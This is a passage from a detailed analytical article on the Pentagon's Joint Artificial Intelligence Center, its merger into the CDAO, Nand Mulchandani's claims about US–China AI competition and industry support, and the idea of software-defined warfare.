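He was also a little unfair to his predecessors. Under the spring procedure, a project could begin with a user's need, and the partner was supposed to sign before development started. The sales-force model that Mulchandani described to VentureBeat in May had the same aim.

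Groen did, however, shift the priority from JAIC's own output to other people's. In the spring, the center had still explained the realignment as a more efficient way to run an "AI product and delivery pipeline". The flyaway teams, the referrals to contractors and his offer to assess whether an office was ready for AI also seem to have been new.

The change was less sharp in practice than in his speeches. General Atomics had just won a $93 million deal to develop an AI-enabled sensor for the center to use on drones, and FedScoop reported in December that most of the center's budget went to warfighting.

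### What became of the enabling model

The center got its contracting authority through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Without that authority, the center had needed to go through other agencies for both of its largest contracts.

Mulchandani, by then back as chief technology officer, told Army Sustainment in late 2021 that all the services were developing AI on the JCF. He didn't say how many users or finished products there were, so this could mean anything from a few trial projects to regular use.

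Deloitte's order ended on 16 November 2022, 21 months before its last possible date. The government had committed $58.4 million, just over half of the possible total, according to HigherGov. The contract record contains no reason for the early end. It is also unclear what happened to the platform, since the department could have kept the software running under another contract.

The center no longer existed by then. In 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed it, along with the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff, the Maven program and Advana, the department's data analytics platform, according to *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025). The new office reported to the deputy secretary of defense, as some of the people RAND interviewed had wanted the JAIC to do. It also put AI and the department's data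 under one organization, which made sense because the center had spent so much of its time on data infrastructure.

Governance remained slow. In November 2024, a DoD Office of Inspector General evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's (CDAO) AI services and governance found the office overdue on an AI policy and a plan to carry out the department's AI strategy. The complaint in 2020 had been similar, even though the new office had more senior backing. In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief, in a year when many of the office's senior leaders and technical staff left.

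In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, who had become head of the CDAO that January, said the department was moving from "strategic enablement" to "disciplined delivery", according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). He called the earlier approach piecemeal and wanted to deliver new tools in a few months instead of two or three years. On its face, this reverses Groen's 2020 move.

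But Stanley's office was still equipping others. He planned to rely much more on the Tradewinds marketplace, which keeps the name of the 2020 portal, to find suppliers. His office had also just released Agent Builder, which lets employees with little coding experience make AI agents for their own work. Employees made about 20,000 agents in two weeks, some for jobs as simple as writing memos. This is much closer to Mulchandani's victory gardens than anything his center could offer in 2020, although the count doesn't measure how many people kept using the agents.

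## What Mulchandani argued about China, technology companies and software

As acting director, Mulchandani explained the center to outsiders in briefings for Pentagon reporters on 8 July and 10 September 2020, and in interviews and a webinar that summer. He argued that the United States was ahead of China in military AI, that technology companies wanted to work with the Pentagon, and that the military had to get much better at software. These arguments depended on one another because the lead he claimed over China came mostly from American companies, and the Pentagon could benefit from their technology only if it learned to buy and run it.

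### China

In July Mulchandani responded to press reports that China had become the world leader in AI. His main premise, quoted in The Washington Times (2020), was that leadership in military AI is "inherently application specific and context specific". In September he added that AI is not one technology, so it is hard to call a whole country ahead or behind.

Mulchandani conceded that China led in some applications. He said its military and police had the world's most advanced facial recognition for mass surveillance and the best analysis of Chinese text for censoring the internet and the media. *U.S. Leads in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), MilitarySpot's reprint of a Pentagon news story, reports his explanation that the Pentagon had the technical ability to build such systems but did not invest in them because the Constitution and privacy laws protect Americans' data. He also denied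 that tools of repression counted as "forward progress". He said the JAIC was not investing in any facial recognition.

Mulchandani's distinction is sensible, since censorship software can't detect submarines, but he overstated it. Facial recognition is a kind of image analysis, and so was Project Maven's software for finding objects in drone video. Censorship software processes text, as the center's fire support assistant was supposed to do. Chinese engineers who worked on surveillance may well have learned things that their military could use.

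He offered much less support for the claim that the United States led in military uses. In July he pointed to the center's own work, describing Project Salus, the pandemic supply tool, as an example of what the Pentagon did invest in. By then Salus took in 40 to 50 streams of data and could also predict traffic bottlenecks and hotel vacancies. Salus was useful, but it isn't evidence of how the American and Chinese militaries compare.

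Three other officials backed him at the center's September symposium and the accompanying press briefing, according to Breaking Defense. Gen. John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled people predicting five years earlier that China would be ahead by 2020. "I don't think they are," he said, crediting American industry. Col. Brad Boyd, the head of the warfighting initiative, said that for military purposes the United States had "the best data sets in the world" after 19 years of continuous combat. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing, said that China prepared its data largely by "brute force", with large numbers of people labeling it by hand, whereas the center wanted to automate the work.

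These claims vary in quality, and nobody at either briefing offered a measurement, such as test results on the same task or a count of systems in use. Hyten gave an opinion about a forecast. Boyd weakened his own point by adding that the military left "a lot of data on the floor", and most of those 19 years were spent fighting insurgents, who had no navy or air force like China's. Pinelis described a real difference in method, but a country with enough people can still label its data by hand, and she did not compare the quality or cost of the results.

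Three weeks later, a reporter asked Deasy, the chief information officer, to name particular areas of AI where China was ahead. "I don't have specific intel," he replied, and he said he had seen nothing that made him think the Pentagon needed to catch up (Defense Writers Group, 2020). There may have been no such area, or Deasy, who ran the Pentagon's computer networks, may have been the wrong person to ask.

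The gap was difficult to measure. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) found no easy way to evaluate leadership in AI. Comparing individual applications was a reasonable way to start, but it let Mulchandani choose the applications, including military ones that outsiders could not inspect.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, later compared the two countries in six areas that he considered necessary for AI. He gave the United States a narrow edge in talent, hardware and algorithms, and put China ahead in accumulating data, deploying applications and integrating different functions, according to Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas*. Mulchandani and Hyten had talked mostly about talent and companies, while Work's comparison included deployment, which was the center's job. In April 2021, at a Pentagon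 briefing with Groen, Work said that American technical predominance was "under severe threat" from China, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Mulchandani also counted allies as part of the American position. On 15 and 16 September the center hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for defense ministries and armed forces, which he said "embodies American leadership in AI". JAIC (2020) put the number of countries at 13, presumably counting the United States, and listed 12 delegations, including those of Britain, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The delegates mostly discussed ethical principles and how to apply them while building AI.

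The center hoped the group would later agree on ways to share data and develop tools together. Allied data might have offset some of China's advantage, but the center's account of the meeting includes no data-sharing agreement.

Mulchandani's claim about American companies has held up better than his claim about the military. The Atlantic Council's *Software-defined warfare* (2025) still put the United States ahead in commercial AI, but described U.S. defense institutions as poorly built to adopt new technology quickly. As of late 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. That gap does not show which military uses the models better, so the evidence for his military claim is still thin.

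### Technology companies

In September Mulchandani acknowledged that American companies, not the Pentagon, were leading the world in AI, and said the department's task was "absorbing and wielding" what they made. That required companies to cooperate, and some had been reluctant.

In the best-known case, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven after many employees objected that the work was unethical. Some were particularly upset that Maven's software could help commanders pick targets.

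Two years later Mulchandani told reporters that the center had "overwhelming support and interest" from the technology industry. He said it had contracts and work under way with all the major technology and AI companies, "including Google". The press accounts do not describe Google's work for the center or include its monetary value.

He thought companies had little reason to object. He said that the Pentagon worked under stricter rules than China or Russia, that it could not use surveillance data on US citizens, and that the center was not building autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense considered him a better messenger than Shanahan, whose decades in uniform and time on Maven had caused some friction in Silicon Valley.

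Deasy said at the symposium that the center was working with more than 120 companies as "prime and subprime vendors", meaning contractors and their subcontractors, and that he believed the two sides had "turned the corner". Breaking Defense reported that more than 3,000 people had signed up for the event. Deasy later spoke of more than 2,500 individual companies and think tanks, but he probably meant people, since otherwise almost everyone would have come from a different organization.

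Mulchandani said the Pentagon had access to all the industry's technology and partnerships. The Breaking Defense reporter questioned this, citing Google's departure and the bureaucracy that had made even willing companies miserable.

Deasy's figure does not resolve either doubt. Google already had a contract when its employees protested, so it would have appeared on a list of the Pentagon's AI vendors in early 2018. Executives sign contracts, so a count of contracts does not show whether the engineers agree with the work or would refuse to do it.

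The count is an equally poor guide to the technology. A subcontractor that labels images counts as much as a company with a leading model, and a large company might sell the Pentagon cloud storage while keeping its best AI researchers on other projects. The center's two biggest orders went to consulting firms, Booz Allen Hamilton and Deloitte, which could bring in other companies' products only if those companies were willing to sell them. A list of which leading companies had declined to bid, and what conditions the others had attached, would have been more informative.

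The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 centered on the company's conditions for military work. Anthropic objected only to fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not to all military work.

Those were nearly the same two uses that Mulchandani had told companies not to worry about in 2020. He was describing the law and what the center was building at the time, whereas Anthropic wanted to limit what the Pentagon could do with its product. This time the company itself objected, not only its employees. The dispute does not disprove the support Mulchandani described in 2020, but a company can be willing to sell to the Pentagon and still refuse to allow the uses the Pentagon wants most.

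### "Just tech" and software-defined warfare

On 10 September Mulchandani said that AI was "just tech", and that the Pentagon had to "get good at acquiring, deploying and operating software at scale", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. If companies already had the best AI, the department's main problem was getting it to work inside a very large organization. In October, when he was chief technology officer again, he called deployment "the real tricky part", because nobody was going to throw away their existing software and military hardware, as quoted in Rivers (2020), *JAIC’s Nand Mulchandani on Global AI Partnerships, Ethical Framework Dev’t*.

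The phrase usefully counters the mystique around AI, but it leaves out how machine learning differs from ordinary software. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, while a machine learning model picks up patterns from data and may fail when conditions change. A military that became excellent at buying and running ordinary software would still have to collect data, retrain its models and test them again.

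Mulchandani made a broader case for software in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Making War A Software Problem* (2020), published just before the symposium. Weapons take years to change, but programmers can rewrite code quickly. Each side in a war keeps adapting to the other, so he expected the side that learned and changed its plans faster to win. He therefore argued that the military should become "more software-centric rather than being hardware-centric", an approach called "software-defined warfare" in the interview.

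Mulchandani's model for military forces was virtualization, in which software manages a pool of physical machines. When demand for a website jumps, for example, a cloud company's software can bring more servers into use within seconds, without a technician. "We can't digitize infantry," he said, "but we can digitize the information about the infantry." That meant knowing where the ammunition was, how many people were sick and which units were ready to deploy.

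Staff officers often tracked such things with spreadsheets and sticky notes because their computers could not exchange data. By contrast, he said, an investment firm like Goldman Sachs could spot a price difference and write software to exploit it before it disappeared. He wondered whether warfare was approaching a "Netflix DVD moment", like Netflix's move from mailing discs to streaming.

Once connected, the systems would turn a commander's plan into instructions. Some would go to people, who might have to fly an aircraft somewhere or unload supplies. Others could pass directly between machines, for example to assign a laser a drone to shoot down. Mulchandani insisted in the same interview that people would keep control of targeting, but they might not be able to check instructions closely if these were sent between machines for speed.

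At the August webinar, he described an even faster way of working, according to C4ISRNET. A service member would write code for one task, quickly get permission to run it, use it and throw it away. If the military reached that point, he said, "we will have won the next war". He wanted the military to be the "world's best software company", one that happened to be in the military business.

Errors in such code could kill people, while an investment firm's errors usually cost it money. In an October lecture with Shanahan at the Naval Postgraduate School, Mulchandani said that if he could not explain, understand and test a piece of AI, he could not secure it or deploy it to good effect (Tonthat, 2020, *Leaders Discuss Artificial Intelligence for National Security*). Developers writing code for a single task have little time for any of that. Their code could still meet his standard if a shared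 platform did most of the checking in advance, with approved tools and automatic tests. The Joint Common Foundation might eventually have done this, but it was not ready in 2020.

In *Compiling Advantage*, Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, and Dan Patt shared the goal of adaptable software but warned that adaptability "is not an inherent feature of software". The spreadsheets that Mulchandani complained about were software, and old programs can be as hard to change as old weapons.

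Mulchandani and Shanahan developed the idea in *Software-Defined Warfare*, a 27-page report that the Washington think tank CSIS published in September 2022. In 2020 Mulchandani had mostly discussed how forces would plan and fight, but the report was about the design of the whole Defense Department. Defense One's *DOD Must Put Software at the Core of Its Operations, Report Says* (2022) quotes Mulchandani and Shanahan's complaint that federal agencies began as "industrial-age, hardware-centric organizations". The two men wanted an architecture that could expand on demand and adapt to changing conditions at a much lower cost.

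*Software-defined warfare* (Shanahan and Mulchandani, 2022), an op-ed version of the report, used business history to explain the urgency. It began with the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 essay on how software was "eating the world", and recalled how digital companies had since driven slower ones out of business. The Pentagon has no domestic rival that could displace it, so it may learn that it has fallen behind only when a war starts. Mulchandani had also become less confident. In July 2020 he said the United States was taking many of the steps needed to preserve its military advantage, but the report warned that continued dominance was "not a guaranteed outcome".

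By then he had become the CIA's first chief technology officer. He held the post from June 2022 to June 2025, then stayed on as an adviser to the agency and joined the Hoover Institution at Stanford as a visiting fellow for 2025–26.

The report's diagnosis was hardly new. In a review titled *Software-Defined Warfare*, Magnuson notes that Mulchandani and Shanahan themselves acknowledged hundreds of earlier works on how the Pentagon should change the way it builds weapons. But the phrase "software-defined warfare" caught on. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, set up a commission on the subject, which published its findings in *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare Final Report* (2025).

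Progress has been slower on the approvals that Mulchandani wanted to speed up. In January 2026, Rob Vietmeyer, the Pentagon's chief software officer, was still explaining why paper-based risk assessments and slow approval cycles no longer worked, according to Fed Gov Today's *The Pentagon Is Breaking Up With Paper* (2026).
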